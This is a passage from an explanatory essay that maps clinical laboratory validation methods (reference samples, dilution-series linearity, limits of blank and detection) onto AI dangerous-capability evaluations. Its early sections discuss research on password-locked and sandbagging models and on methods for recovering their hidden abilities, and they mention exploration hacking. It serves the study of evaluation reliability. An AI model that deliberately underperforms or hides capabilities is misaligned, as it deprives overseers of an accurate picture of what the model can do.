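The recovery can be used to correct an unknown model's score only if that model has a hidden ability that responds to the elicitation in the same proportion as the known model's did. Suppose the unknown model scores 20% at first and 32% after the same elicitation. Dividing the 12-point gain by the recovery of 0.75 gives 16 points, and thus a corrected score of 36%. If the model had no hidden ability, the 12 points would be the ordinary benefit of training, and the correction would add 4 points that don't exist. If it had a large hidden ability that the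 elicitation couldn't reach, its score would stay at 20%, and both the gain and the correction would be zero.

Dividing the whole score by 0.75 would be worse, because it would give 64% for the locked model itself, whose score with the password is 60%.

A recovery figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust an elicitation method at all. A team could require, say, at least 90% recovery on several locked models before using the method in a dangerous-capability test. It should also run the method on an ordinary model and a blank to see how much the method itself adds to the score.

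### Which methods recovered the ability?

Training on good demonstrations has worked best. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on several kinds of task. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice benchmark MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

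The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that weaker model but often stayed far below its own score with the password, no matter how many demonstrations it was given. Testers of a hazardous capability may have this problem if the model is better at the task than anyone who could write a demonstration.

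Without good demonstrations, testers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the ability this way on some tasks. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was so weak at the start that it found few correct solutions to learn from. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model with 14 billion parameters. Training on demonstrations fully restored a weakly locked and a strongly locked version within about 80 and 100 steps respectively, but reinforcement learning failed on the strongly locked one.

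Prompting was unreliable. When Taylor and colleagues' testers tried many prompts on five models, two of which were locked, some of the ordinary models improved more than one of the locked models did. Training on one correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of both locked models. Training on a different test was less dependable, and training the models not to refuse requests didn't help.

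In that study, restoring an ability was easier than telling which models were underperforming. The testers classified one of the five models correctly before they could train them and two afterwards. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do may not have to determine whether it was underperforming on purpose. But this was one team with few models, so the counts are weak evidence of how often such a check would succeed elsewhere.

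Some newer methods change a model's internal signals without retraining it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) replace part of a model's internal signal with a value taken from honest performance. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the honest and the reduced score, about as much as training did.

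Niyigaba and colleagues switched off a small share of the attention heads, components that pass information between parts of a text. They chose the heads whose connections to related heads weakened most when a model underperformed. In all four models they tested, this recovered more performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average, and it lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 points. The gain varied by model, so a recovery figure from one model may not apply to another. Both methods appear to need an example of honest performance for comparison, which testers of an unknown model may not have.

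### Are artificial gaps easier to close?

A deliberately locked ability may be easier to recover than one hidden for natural reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several possible causes. A password lock can be a very simple rule. They had also trained the models to do the task well with the password, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. And a model with a natural obstacle may never produce a good answer by chance, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to strengthen. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that success on a model whose ability is easy to recover is weak evidence that the method would work on a more capable one.

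This is a question of commutability, but evaluators can't run the usual laboratory check because they would need models that naturally fail to show an ability and whose true ability is known. Greenblatt and colleagues built artificial cases partly because they knew of only a few natural ones. Even artificial cases may not be interchangeable with each other. Le and colleagues found different patterns inside the model depending on whether prompting, training on examples or reinforcement learning caused the underperformance.

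Evaluators could respond by making the reference models more realistic. Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models that had the lock from the start of training with others that received it later. The first group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models had just 18 million parameters and performed a toy task, applying simple functions to numbers. Evaluators could also use several models locked in different ways and report the lowest recovery instead of the average.

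A better reply is to draw conclusions mainly from a method's failures. If locked models are the easy case, a method that recovers only 20% of a locked model's ability shouldn't be trusted on an unknown model, but recovering 100% proves little. There are exceptions, because some methods address problems that locked models don't have. For example, giving Grok 4.20 separate file tools recovered a real ability, but the same change might do nothing for a password-locked model.

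Evaluators could collect more natural cases like this one by keeping older open models and testing them with both the elicitation methods of their time and the best methods available now. The difference in scores would give the minimum size of a natural gap, provided the newer methods didn't teach the models anything. Evaluators could then try a proposed elicitation method on these gaps as well as on the artificial ones.

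## Does the score rise in step with the capability?

A reference model checks a score at one known level of capability. Laboratories also check the levels in between, to see whether the readings keep pace with the true amounts. They call this a linearity study. An assay is linear over an interval if its readings there are proportional to the true values:

measured value = k × true value

The factor k has to be constant, but it doesn't have to be 1. If every reading is 10% too high, doubling the concentration still doubles the reading.

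### The dilution series

In *Evaluation of Linearity of Quantitative Measurement Procedures*, the current edition of EP06, McEnroe, Durham and colleagues (2020) describe the usual procedure:

- The technician mixes a highly concentrated sample with a blank in known proportions.
- The technician measures each mixture at least twice and averages the readings.
- The laboratory fits a straight line through zero to the averages.
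- It calculates how far each average lies from the line and compares this deviation with an allowance it set in advance.

Their worked example has ten mixtures, from full strength down to one tenth, and allows each to deviate from the line by up to 10%. The average readings ran from 529 units per litre down to 51. A simple least-squares line through zero gives 559 and 56 for those two mixtures, so the strongest reads about 5% low and the weakest about 8% low. The other eight are within 5%, so all ten pass. If a mixture at either end had failed, the laboratory could have left it out and claimed a narrower interval. CLSI's *Developer Validation of Linearity* shows a test whose readings follow the line up to 12 and then fall below it, so its linearity interval ends at 12.

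The 1986 edition of EP06 judged linearity by comparing the scatter around the line with the assay's repeatability. That test could fail a very precise assay for a trivial bend and pass an imprecise one whose noise hid a large bend. Noise would help a benchmark pass in the same way, which is a good reason to copy the newer method.

### What remains without a unit

The technician needs to know only the proportions of the mixtures, not their concentrations. AI testers can't make an equivalent mixture, because they can't prepare a model at half strength. They could let a strong model answer a random half of the tasks and a blank answer the rest. The average score would then fall halfway between the two models' scores, but only because of how averages work, so the testers would learn nothing about capability.

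The score should at least rise whenever the capability rises, but equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in capability only if something outside the test fixes the scale. Some laboratory tests have a similar limitation. According to McEnroe and colleagues, certain antibody tests can't be expected to give linear results for every patient's sample.

A benchmark can fail even the weaker requirement if it has no tasks at the level where a model is improving. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, call this a coverage gap. They place the tasks on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and look for the widest stretch without a task. If a model improves only within that stretch, the score won't change, however often the evaluator repeats the test. They also found that tasks often cluster at certain difficulties. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks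 they examined, the tasks would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to be evenly spread. The same amount of progress therefore changes the score more at some difficulties than at others.

Even prominent tests can have few tasks in the range where they are most needed. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for leading models in 2025.

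### How scoring bends the curve

Even with evenly spread tasks, the way a task is scored can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model has to get all of them right, and it has the same independent chance of success at each. Then:

task success = (success per step)¹⁰

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
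| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising the per-step success rate from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than 3 points to the task score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25. On a test with 20 such tasks, a model would probably score zero at a rate of 0.50, and would more likely than not score zero at 0.70.

Real errors are not independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that they concentrate at a few important points in a text. It cites a study that classed only 9% of tokens as key and found that a model's success at predicting them tracked its performance on tasks. Uneven errors make the curve less steep. If a model never fails a step in half of its ten-step tasks and succeeds at 0.80 per step in the other half, its average is 0.90 per step, but it completes 55% of the tasks instead of the 35% expected if every step had a 0.90 chance of success.

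This arithmetic is central to a dispute about sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produces most such jumps.

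Schaeffer and colleagues tested models of the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, and the improvement became smooth. By generating more test problems, they also found that the small models had been above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics.

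A smoother metric isn't automatically a better one. If the right answer is 4,237, then 4,236 and 9,237 each have one wrong digit, but one misses by 1 and the other by 5,000. Later studies also found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through their training. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, performance began to improve only once the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. This was also true of the probability the models gave to the right answer, which is a continuous metric.
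- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into successes and failures. As models grow, the share of successes rises gradually, but someone who trains one model of each size sees a jump.

The metric therefore explains many jumps but probably not all. For a dangerous-capability test, the all-or-nothing score may still be the right quantity to measure. If an attack needs all ten steps, a model that completes nine has not carried it out, and the real risk can increase as abruptly as the score. The success rate per step is more useful as an early warning, because it rises while the task score is still close to zero.

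### Item response theory as a calibration curve

A curved response is harmless in a laboratory if software corrects for it with a calibration curve, as in the GFAP assay. Item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models developed for human exams, provides a similar curve for test scores:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, two to 88% and three to 95%. A one-unit gain in ability therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 7 near the top.

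The evaluator estimates all three quantities from a table of which models solved which tasks. A percentage score counts all tasks equally, while an ability estimate also depends on which ones the model solved, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains. When *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the curve to eight benchmarks, discrimination varied about tenfold within each, so which tasks a model solved can matter a good deal.

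But IRT doesn't supply the missing unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and equal steps in θ represent equal steps in capability only if the curve has the right shape. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that models can differ systematically in which tasks suit them. Two models with the same θ may therefore be good at different tasks.

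METR takes the difficulty from outside the test, by using the time a skilled person needs for the task. Its curve, as METR (2026) sets it out in a technical note from March, is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

On METR's time-horizon scale, every tenfold increase in task length should be an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked this with 228 tasks and 26 models, in effect a linearity study of the scale. Difficulty for the models rose almost in a straight line over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's 50% time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

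The time horizon can fall even when a model performs better. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original data, occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. METR has tried alternative curves that are less sensitive to such failures. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

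### Substitutes for a dilution series

Evaluators can still build series of models or tasks whose order they know:

| Series | What testers know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model saved during training | Later copies have trained for longer | A particular ability may stall or decline during training |
| Models of one family in several sizes | Larger models usually do better | There are few sizes, and they may differ in other ways |
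| One task with more and more of the solution given | How many steps remain | A hint may give away more than the step it replaces |
| Tasks of increasing length | How many steps or how much human time each needs | Long tasks may require different skills |

Researchers have used several of these for other purposes. The study of models during training used saved copies, and the GPT-3 family had four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) replaces θ, the ability term in the IRT curve, with the logarithm of model size. This ties the scale to a quantity measured independently of the scores, but it works only if size is a good proxy for ability.

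Graded hints seem the most useful for hazardous tasks, because the model and the task stay the same. A model that succeeds at each step with probability 0.70 should complete a ten-step task 2.8% of the time. If testers give it the first five steps, its success rate should rise to 17%, and if they give it the first eight, to 49%. If the rate stays at zero until only the last step is left, probably either one particular step is blocking the model or the harness is faulty.

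Since testers know only the order, such a series can expose a score that fails to rise, but it can't show that the score rises in a straight line.

### A judge that doesn't measure the size of an error

When a judge does the scoring, testers can build a series with known amounts by planting errors of known size. Zhu and Zhang did this with arithmetic solutions. In each of 85 cases, they gave a judge one correct solution and nine with a planted mistake, all worded alike. There were five types of mistake, such as being off by one. The judge ranked each set four times, which gave 3,060 comparisons between a correct solution and a wrong one. A judge that guessed would rank the correct solution higher half the time.

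| Size of the error, relative to the right answer | Correct solution ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 76% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 79% |
| 1% to 10% | 81% |
| 10% to 100% | 99% |
| 100% or more | 90% |

In four of the five types of mistake, the judge did no better as the errors grew. Zhu and Zhang had decided beforehand to rely on these comparisons within each type. For off-by-one mistakes that changed the answer by 100% or more, the judge preferred the correct solution only 33% of the time, though that figure comes from 36 comparisons. With all types combined, the judge could tell right from wrong at every error size and did better with larger errors, but some types tend to produce larger errors and may also be easier to spot.

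The judge could therefore detect that something was wrong, but not how wrong it was. The experiment used one provider and one kind of problem, so other judges may do better. Still, evaluators often ask judges to give partial credit, for instance for how close a model came to a working attack plan. They would need to plant errors in such plans and check that the marks fall as the plans get worse.

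### The bottom of the range

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. IRT handles this with a guessing parameter c, as in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026):

probability of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, (score − c) / (1 − c) gives the share of a test's questions it answered without guessing, where c is the score expected from guessing alone. When c is 25%, a score of 40% becomes 20%. The correction fails if the model can exploit a pattern, for example by always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions.

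Tests without answer options have a floor at zero instead. All models below a certain ability share that score, and the floor is higher if the tasks are long. (Where exactly a score becomes distinguishable from that of a blank is a statistical question about the limit of detection.)

### The top of the range

At the upper end, a test runs out of tasks that are hard enough. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it reported that 31 of them took eight hours or longer. Only five took 16 hours or longer, and none took more than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

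With so few long tasks, individual ones can change the result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR has to estimate the length of any task that nobody has completed. About 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which would make the best models' horizons too high.

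A laboratory with a sample above its measuring range dilutes the sample, measures it again and multiplies the result. AI testers have no equivalent of dilution, so when a model exceeds the range of their tasks, they can report a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", or add harder tasks. METR added harder tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks are much longer, and some are more open-ended.

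Faulty tasks can also limit the range. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced software engineers judged 249 of them broken (34.1%). Some tasks have tests that require details the instructions never mention, so correct solutions fail, and others have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

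If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best reported score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so if the estimate is right, at least 10 points of the 80.3% come from broken tasks.

Lenient tests explain only part of this. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Even if the best model passed all of those tasks and every sound one, it would score only about 75%. The remaining 5 points, or a little under 4 using the agents' lower counts, would have to come from tasks that an honest attempt should have failed because of their tests or instructions. A model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the project's conventions. It may also have seen or looked up the original fix, which passes even an unreasonable test. Or the reviewers may have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could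 solve.

Under any of these explanations, the top of the scale no longer measures only the ability to fix software. A model whose score rises from 70% to 80% may have become a better programmer, or it may have become better at guessing or finding what the tests check for. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. Evaluators who keep using it could score the sound tasks separately, which would at least return the ceiling to 100%.

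## What is the smallest capability a test can detect?

Models that lack a capability don't all get the same score. On four-option questions, guessing gives 25% on average but may give 30% by luck, so a model that scores 30% may have a little of the capability or none. Assays have the same problem, because samples without the substance being measured still give small, varying readings. Laboratories therefore determine the smallest amount of the substance that an assay can reliably distinguish from none.

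### Two errors and three limits

A laboratory testing a sample for a substance can report the substance when it is absent or miss it when it is present. *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation* (Armbruster and Pry, 2008) explains how EP17, the CLSI guideline on detection, derives a limit from each error.

The limit of blank (LoB) controls false alarms. The laboratory measures a blank many times and calculates:

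LoB = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

In a normal distribution, 5% of readings lie more than 1.645 SDs above the mean, so a laboratory that reports the substance only when a reading exceeds the LoB will wrongly report it in one blank in twenty.

The limit of detection (LoD) controls misses. To find it, the laboratory also measures a sample with a small, known amount of the substance:

LoD = LoB + 1.645 × SD of the low-level sample

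If a sample's true level is at the limit of detection, only 5% of its readings fall below the limit of blank, compared with half for a sample whose true level is at the limit of blank. A traditional shortcut sets the detection limit at the blank mean plus two standard deviations, without testing a low-level sample. Armbruster and Pry quote a criticism that this "defines only the ability to measure nothing".

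The limit of quantitation (LoQ) is the lowest level at which the assay meets a goal for precision and bias that the laboratory set in advance. It can equal the LoD but can't be lower. The lower end of the GFAP assay's range, 2.3 pg/mL, is an LoQ for which Demos and colleagues required a total error below 25%.

The reasoning comes from radioactivity measurement, where chemists have used hypothesis tests for detection since at least 1962, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015). *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (Currie, 1968) gave it a standard form. According to NIST's retrospective of the same title, Currie applied eight common definitions of the detection limit to one simple measurement and got results that spanned a factor of nearly 1,000. He also separated the uses of the LoB and the LoD, which people still confuse. An analyst compares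 a reading with the LoB, which Currie called the critical level, to decide whether the substance is present. The LoD describes what the test can detect, and the analyst knows it before measuring the sample.

The current edition of EP17, *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (Pierson-Perry, Vaks and colleagues, 2012), describes these studies as particularly important when the level that matters for a medical decision is close to zero. The level that matters is also close to zero in some dangerous-capability tests, because the developer wants to notice the first signs of an ability.

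### When the readings aren't normally distributed

The factor 1.645 is correct only for a normal distribution. For other distributions, EP17 ranks the blank readings and takes the one at the 95th percentile:

position = 0.95 × number of blanks + 0.5

Yang, Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma*, measured 60 blanks, which put the LoB at position 57.5 in the ranked readings. The 57th reading was 0.00 pg/mL and the 58th was 0.02, so the LoB was 0.01. Most of the blanks read between −0.12 and −0.08, but a few were much higher. The formula that assumes a normal distribution gives an LoB of about −0.03, and at least four of the 60 blanks were above that.

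The SD of their low-level sample was 0.01 pg/mL, so the LoD came to 0.026 pg/mL. But that sample contained 0.1 pg/mL, about four times the LoD. Armbruster and Pry recommend confirming an LoD by measuring samples at that concentration and checking that no more than 5% of the readings fall below the LoB. Also, the blanks were plain buffer solution, although the assay is meant for plasma.

Scores of weak models could be skewed in the same way, for instance if most runs fail but a few succeed through a loophole. The rank method can handle skewed scores, but it needs many runs. With 60 blanks, the LoB depends mainly on the four highest results.

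### A benchmark of 200 questions

Suppose a benchmark has 200 four-option questions, and the blank is a model that guesses:

SD of blank = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 3.06 points

LoB = 25 + 1.645 × 3.06 = 30.0%

The SD is slightly larger for a model that knows some answers. At a true score of 35.6% it is 3.39 points, and this is the level at which the second formula works out:

LoD = 30.0 + 1.645 × 3.39 = 35.6%

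After correction for guessing, a score of 35.6% becomes (35.6 − 25) / 75 = 14%. The benchmark can therefore reliably detect a model that knows about 14% of the answers. About two times out of three, a model that knows 5% would score too low to be distinguished from one that guesses every answer.

The LoQ depends on how precise the estimate must be. If the SD of the estimated share of known answers can be at most 20% of that share, the LoQ is a score of about 42.5%, which corresponds to 23% of answers known. With the stricter 10% limit that Currie used, the LoQ is a score of about 60%, or 46% known.

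More questions lower the limits:

| Questions | LoB | LoD | Answers known at the LoD | Same, with an extra run-to-run SD of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.1% | 46.7% | 29% | 30% |
| 200 | 30.0% | 35.6% | 14% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 27.3% | 29.6% | 6% | 11% |

The last column adds variation that moves all the answers in a run together, such as a server fault that cuts replies short. This variation barely changes the LoD with 50 questions but nearly doubles it with 1,000. Even with unlimited questions, the LoD would be 2 × 1.645 × 2 = 6.6 points above chance, equivalent to knowing 9% of the answers. Averaging runs from different days would lower that figure.

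(The table treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool. If only these 200 questions matter, the model knows the same ones every time, and the LoD falls slightly, to 13% of answers known.)

### How to report a low score

The limits divide the scores on the 200-question test into four groups:

| Score | Report |
|---|---|
| Up to 30.0% | Not detected. A model that knew 14% or more would rarely score this low |
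| 30.0% to 35.6% | Probably more than guessing, but a repeat may not confirm it |
| 35.6% to 42.5% | Detected, but the share of known answers is too uncertain to state |
| Above 42.5% | The estimated share of known answers, with its error |

About one guesser in twenty scores above 30.0%, so a developer that tests many weak models will find some of them in the second row. A model with a true score of 32% would also score 30.0% or lower in about three repeats out of ten. It makes sense to retest models in that row with new questions. Fewer than one guesser in a thousand would exceed 35.6%, so the evaluator can be confident that a model scoring above that is doing better than guessing.

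Laboratories make a similar distinction for HIV. According to the *HIV-1 RNA Test Results Reporting Guide* from the US Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), a test can detect the virus at levels between the LoD and the LoQ but can't measure how much there is.

The College of American Pathologists' *Educational Discussion* (2017) reports that when the College sent laboratories a sample with no added PSA, a protein that doctors monitor after prostate surgery, 327 of 2,642 responses gave the result as "0". The College calls this poor practice, because every instrument has a lower limit above zero and the laboratory should report "less than" that limit. Rounding to two decimals may excuse some of these responses. An evaluator who writes "no knowledge of the subject" after a model scores 26% on the 200-question test makes the same mistake, because the result supports only the claim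 that the model knows less than about 14% of the answers.

### What counts as a blank?

Random guessing is a convenient blank because its expected score can be calculated. But CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide* accepts a prepared blank only if it behaves like patients' samples in the assay. Random guessing doesn't behave like a language model, which reads the answer options.

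This difference can be large. On the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. With that strategy as the blank, a 200-question test has a limit of blank (LoB) of 51.8% and a limit of detection of 57.5%. Their unfiltered model, which had learned the subject, scored about 50%. On a test of this size, that score would be far above the LoB for guessing but just below the LoB for the longest-answer rule. The score alone can't show whether the model used answer length as a cue. The best remedy is to rewrite the questions so that the cue no longer works, which also lowers the limit.

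A weak language model can exploit some cues too, so it's often a more realistic blank than a guesser. But it may also fail for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. If it guesses but gives a tenth of its answers in an unreadable format, it averages 22.5% and the LoB drops to 27.4%. More than a fifth of guessers whose answers are all readable would then count as capable.

For a test of knowledge, the closest thing to a true blank is a model trained without the relevant text, since it can still read the questions and use cues in them. If this model is much smaller than the one under test, it may be worse at using those cues, which would make the limit of blank (LoB) too low.

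For an agent, evaluators could use the same model without its tools as the blank. Suppose the agent must inspect some files and then choose one of four answers. If the model scores 40% without access to the files, the tools can add at most 60 percentage points. This blank removes the use of tools but not what the model has memorised, which may be hazardous in itself. On open-ended tasks, such a blank may score zero every time, and the resulting SD of zero makes these formulas useless.

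The LoB should also be based on more than one blank. A model that always picks the longest answer gets the same score every time on the same questions, so 60 runs would have an SD of zero. The 51.8% above includes an SD of 3.5 points from the choice of questions, which rerunning the same questions can't measure. Under CLSI's guide, even a laboratory that is only checking a manufacturer's LoB should use at least two blank samples over three days, with 20 or more readings in total. Demos and colleagues used four batches of diluent as blanks, calculated the limits separately for each reagent lot and kept the highest. An evaluator could likewise test several weak models and use the highest LoB.

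### Do the 5% error rates suit a safety test?

The two 5% rates are a convention. The detection limit as defined by IUPAC, the international chemistry union, includes a multiplier that is chosen according to the desired confidence level. In a dangerous-capability test, a miss may mean releasing a hazardous model without safeguards, while a false alarm may mean only a few more days of testing.

Here are three choices for the 200-question test:

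| False alarms | Misses at the LoD | Score that counts as detection | LoD | Answers known at the LoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Above 30.0% | 35.6% | 14% |
| 5% | 1% | Above 30.0% | 38.0% | 17% |
| 20% | 1% | Above 27.6% | 35.4% | 14% |

The second row keeps the same threshold and only weakens the evaluator's claim, so the test is no better at finding capable models. The third row reduces misses from 5% to 1% for a model that knows 14% of the answers, but it also produces a false alarm for one in five models that only guess.

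Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common capable models are. Suppose one tested model in ten can answer 14% of the questions without guessing and the others can answer none. Moving from the first row to the third adds 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 false alarms per model tested and prevents 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 misses. The change is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 34 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely if an alarm only leads to a longer test, but much less likely if it automatically stops a release.

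A developer may also test for many hazards at once. With 20 independent tests, a model that has none of the capabilities has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% rate and a 99% chance at the 20% rate. Developers will tend to ignore alarms that go off for almost every model, so a lenient threshold is practical only with a good second test. Adding more questions is better where the team can write them, because it allows both error rates to fall.

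### The smallest difference between two models

An evaluator who compares two models faces the same two errors. Neither score is known in advance, and the difference between two equally noisy scores has an SD √2 times as large as that of one. Currie's multipliers for a blank measured alongside the sample apply here:

smallest detectable difference = 2 × 1.645 × √2 × SD = 4.65 × SD

In the repeat runs of SWE-Bench-Verified by Bjarnason and colleagues, the median SD between runs was 1.5 points. With one run per agent, an observed lead of 3.5 points (2.33 SDs) would count as a detected difference. But if the true difference were 3.5 points, the evaluator would miss it half the time. It has to be 7.0 points for a 95% chance of detection. (This is for an evaluator who asks whether one particular model is better. If either might be, the figure rises by about a tenth.)

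If the result should also hold for similar tasks, the choice of tasks adds error. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this error, because only tasks that exactly one model solves affect the difference in scores. If two models attempt the same 200 tasks and disagree on 20% of them, with one right and the other wrong, their true difference must be about 10 points for the test to detect it. If each model had its own 200 tasks and scored around 60%, the difference would have to be about 16 points. It would be sensible for a leaderboard to give neighbouring models a shared rank when their scores differ by less than the detectable difference.

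In an extreme case, Zhu and Zhang had a judge estimate the probability that a partly shown arithmetic solution would be correct. They ranked four candidate solutions per problem by these probabilities and repeated some of the measurements. A typical probability changed by only 0.0067 between repeats, well within the limit they had set. But the original and repeated rankings had a median correlation of only 0.40 (1 means identical order), below the 0.90 they had required.

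The candidates were too close together. Zhu and Zhang found the smallest gap between neighbours in each group of four, and the median of these gaps was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The noise was around 10⁻³ to 10⁻², roughly ten million times larger. If the noise were independent between repeats, the formula above would require something like 10¹⁶ repeats per candidate to resolve such a gap.

They also simulated a design in which the judge would answer yes or no many times for each solution and the answers would be averaged:

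| Answers per measurement | Total calls to the judge | Median rank correlation | Simulated studies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11,968 | 0.33 | 0 of 500 |
| 100 | 149,600 | 0.40 | 0 of 500 |
| 500 | 748,000 | 0.57 | 0 of 500 |

In 12 of the 32 groups, at least two candidates were exactly tied, and no amount of averaging can rank them. The simulation used the measured probabilities as the true ones, so it doesn't predict how a different set of solutions would perform.

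Zhu and Zhang attribute the tiny gaps to their choice of problems. In about 84% of the problems, the four candidates were either all correct or all wrong, so there was little to rank. Models on a leaderboard usually differ by far more than 10⁻¹⁰, so their rankings should be more stable than this. Even so, a pilot for a benchmark should measure the typical gap between models as well as the noise. Zhu and Zhang recommend judging a ranking only on pairs whose gap exceeds a bound based on the noise, and setting the exclusion rule in advance.

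They also warn against giving a judge one detection limit for all errors. Their judge's ability to spot planted mistakes depended more on the type of mistake than on its size, so a combined limit would change with the mix of mistakes in the test. An evaluator who uses a judge to find flaws in an attack plan, for example, would need a separate limit for each type of flaw.

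## What does a failed attempt at a hazardous task rule out?

Many dangerous-capability tests have no answer options to guess from, such as those that require a model to break into a simulated computer network. Unless the grader has a loophole, a model without the ability scores zero every time, so the limit of blank is zero and a single genuine success shows that the ability exists. Failures are harder to interpret, because a capable model can fail too.

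### When every attempt fails

If a model succeeds with probability p at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the success rate that n attempts would reveal at least once with 95% probability:

detectable success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n attempts at a hazardous task fail, the evaluator can rule out a success rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, but not a lower one. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the approximation is close for more than about 30 attempts.

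| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Expected successes at that rate in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 |
| 10 | 26% | 260 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Laboratories use the same reasoning for molecular tests, which detect genetic material, such as a virus's. Blanks almost always test negative, so the laboratory tests many portions of a diluted sample instead. The limit of detection is the concentration at which 95% of the portions test positive. Even a perfect test comes back negative when a portion happens to contain no copies of the virus. If portions contain three copies on average, about 5% of them contain none, so the limit can't be much below three copies per portion. The rule of three comes from the same calculation. At a success rate of 3/n, a series of n attempts contains three successes on average, and about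 5% of such series contain none.

The last column of the table matters when someone can run a model many times. At a success rate of 1%, 1,000 independent attempts give ten expected successes. How much this helps an attacker depends on the consequences of the failures. Someone who wants a working program can discard 990 that don't work, but 990 failed break-ins at one company would probably alert its staff.

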